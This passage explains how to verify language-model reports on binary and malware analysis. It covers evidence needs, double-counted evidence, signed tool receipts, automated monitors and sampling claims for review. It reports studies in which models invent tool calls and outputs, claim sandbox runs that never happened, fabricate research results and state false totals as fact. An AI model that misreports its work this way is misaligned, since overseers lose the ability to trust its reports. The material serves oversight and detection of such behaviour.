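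### Why real evidence can prove too little

A program might contain the string `keylog_start` because it records keystrokes, because its author abandoned the feature or copied a library that includes the name, or because it is a virus scanner that looks for keyloggers. A model's claim that cites the string is grounded in the file, but the string doesn't show that the program can record anything.

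Different claims need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The file contains this text | The bytes at the cited offset |
| The program can record keystrokes | Code that reads and stores them, and a way for the program to reach that code |
| The program recorded keystrokes in a test | A recording of what it did while running in isolation |
| The program never records keystrokes | An analysis of all its code, including any it unpacks while running |

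A single test run can't establish the last claim, because the program may wait for a date or a command. Compiling and running recovered source code can do part of this checking.

Some systems build such checks into the analysis. *Veritas* (2026) looks for vulnerabilities in programs without symbols by combining a language model with static analysis and tests of the running program. *Malaika* (2026) connects claims about malware to evidence scattered through the code. According to the paper, it produces better reports and more precise attribution than earlier language-model systems, and is more conservative and cheaper than leading general agents.

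In Choi's MARS system, the model produces claims, and fixed rules turn them into a verdict. A reviewer can therefore see which claims led to the label "malicious". But the rules apply even to false claims, so someone still has to check the claims against the program.

### Counting one origin once

Counting the same evidence twice can make a weak claim look strong. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 10% probability that `sample.bin` deletes files, and thinks the text `wipe_all` is five times as likely to appear in a program that does as in one that doesn't. Finding the text raises the odds from 1:9 to 5:9, a probability of 36%. If the reviewer then counts the same text in Ghidra's listing as a second finding of equal weight, the odds rise to 25:9, a probability of 74%.

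That second step is a mistake. Once `strings` has found the text, Ghidra will probably list it too, whether or not the program deletes files, so the second listing should leave the odds that it does almost unchanged.

In *When Binaries Talk Back*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) used a benchmark called RARE-Bench to measure the effect of mistakenly counting records from the same origin as separate evidence. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote draft reports on 20 programs, and a fixed rule decided whether each claim had enough evidence. When the rule counted these records separately, 23 of 40 false claims passed. When it grouped them, no false claims passed, and all 40 true claims still did.

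The drafts, citations and threshold were the same both times. When Santos-Grueiro gave every record a different made-up origin, the grouping rule made exactly the same decisions as the rule without grouping. This is strong evidence that the grouping caused the improvement.

Using more tools can make the problem worse. In a second test, the models received the combined output of three analysis tools. All 32 false claims passed without grouping, and none passed with it. In a run on half of the programs, the models received one tool's output at a time, and no false claims passed even without grouping.

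In 16 of those 32 cases, the records had different locations but a common source, so comparing locations wasn't enough. The software had to know how each record was derived. A reviewer with only a finished report may not be able to reconstruct that history. The programs were synthetic, so the rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary work.

### Commands that never ran

A report can also cite the output of a command that the model never ran. The Gemini 2.5 Pro transcript that inspired Base64Bench in 2025 contained invented program output. In the forum post *how do you know an llm actually used its tools*, the author asked Qwen3 for Apple's stock price without giving it any tools. The model invented a tool called `get_stock_price` and gave a dollar figure. The author ran only 6 to 14 trials per condition, too few to show how common this behavior is.

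Anthropic's newer models may do this less often. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Claude Mythos Preview had the best results of any Claude model tested by April 2026 on nearly every honesty measure. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to falsely claim to have completed a task. OpenAI has reported similar problems, according to R&D World, which quotes the GPT-5.6 system card as acknowledging "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

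*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined 13 agents built on older models, using simulated tools for tasks such as checking the weather. Depending on the model, 0 to 42.5% of runs reported results without running any tool. The surrounding software was partly responsible. In 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model ran no tool, the model wrote a tool request and a final answer together, and the software accepted the answer and stopped before carrying out the request.

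Reading the answers was a poor way to detect unsupported claims. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% when a program compared its answers with short reference texts, but 5.6% when a log-based check also required the right tool calls and results. Three annotators who saw only the reference texts agreed closely with one another, but their majority verdict differed from the log-based check in 18 cases. The tools' outputs supported the check in 16 of these and the annotators in none. In eight of the 18, the agent had run no tools and described a plausible result.

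A tool log can settle such a case. Suppose the report on `sample.bin` also claims that the model ran the program in a sandbox and saw no network connections. The log contains three entries:

```
14:02:11  wc -c sample.bin              exit 0
14:02:13  xxd -l 20 sample.bin          exit 0
14:02:19  strings -a -t x sample.bin    exit 0
```

If the log is complete and doesn't show the sandbox run, the run never happened. The log has to come from the software that runs the tools, because a model can write a convincing fake log in its answer. It also has to cover every tool and any other agents that did part of the work.

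*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes making such records hard to fake by having the software sign a receipt for every tool call with a secret key that the model doesn't have. A checker then compares the model's claims with the receipts. In tests, the checker caught 94.2% of invented tool references and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing, and added less than 15 milliseconds per response. But Basu made the test cases by inserting errors into correct answers, so the checker may do worse on errors that models make themselves.

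A log entry proves only that a call took place, so the reviewer also has to read the call's inputs and outputs. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that sent a new employee an email saying the staff handbook was attached. The log contained the call that sent the email, but the call had no attachment.

Even an answer that matches the log can be wrong. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately caused tool faults in 2,100 runs with four agents. When the tool returned partial data, 38.3% of runs ended with a false answer stated as fact, compared with 15.3% when the system denied access. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The log would show that the tool ran and returned rows that add up to $32,000. A reviewer would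 have to go back to the original table to find the error, so reviewers should extract evidence again and not just copy it from the log.

### What to check when time is short

A script can check in seconds whether a cited string or offset exists, but an expert can need hours to decide whether a function records keystrokes. It therefore makes sense to run the script on every claim and have experts review only selected ones.

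Kaynar and colleagues built an automated monitor on this principle. Code first checks whether the values in an answer appear in the tool outputs and recalculates totals where possible, and a language model handles only what remains. An earlier version asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 of correct ones.

The full monitor also corrected agents while they worked. It raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrications from 17.3% to 10.8%. It needed an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, while the final check added at most one.

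Simple code checks need testing too. Gurram tried a rule that withheld any answer containing a number absent from the tool outputs, but list numbering and parts of dates also triggered it.

When there are too many claims for a full review, a random sample shows whether the report is generally reliable. Suppose a report makes 60 claims and k of them are unsupported. The chance that a random sample of n claims misses all of them is

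C(60 − k, n) / C(60, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

| Claims checked | Chance of finding at least one of 6 bad claims | Chance of finding a single bad claim |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 17% |
| 20 | 92% | 33% |
| 30 | 99% | 50% |

Checking 20 of a report's 60 claims will usually expose a report with many errors, but if there is only one error, the check will miss it two times out of three. Even if all 20 claims pass, we can only be 95% confident that at most six of the other 40 are wrong.

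A reviewer should check every claim that a decision depends on and sample the rest. If a company plans to block 203.0.113.45, the reviewer should check that address first. Claims that something is absent should also get priority, because they often have no location to cite. The sample should be random, since picking the claims that are easiest to check would favor those with good evidence.

One invented citation is a reason to check the whole report. Chakrabarti found that invented claims tend to come in runs, and in a test by Parekh and colleagues, a model fabricated almost all of an audit. If a full check isn't possible, the reviewer should mark each remaining claim "not checked" so that readers don't assume it passed.
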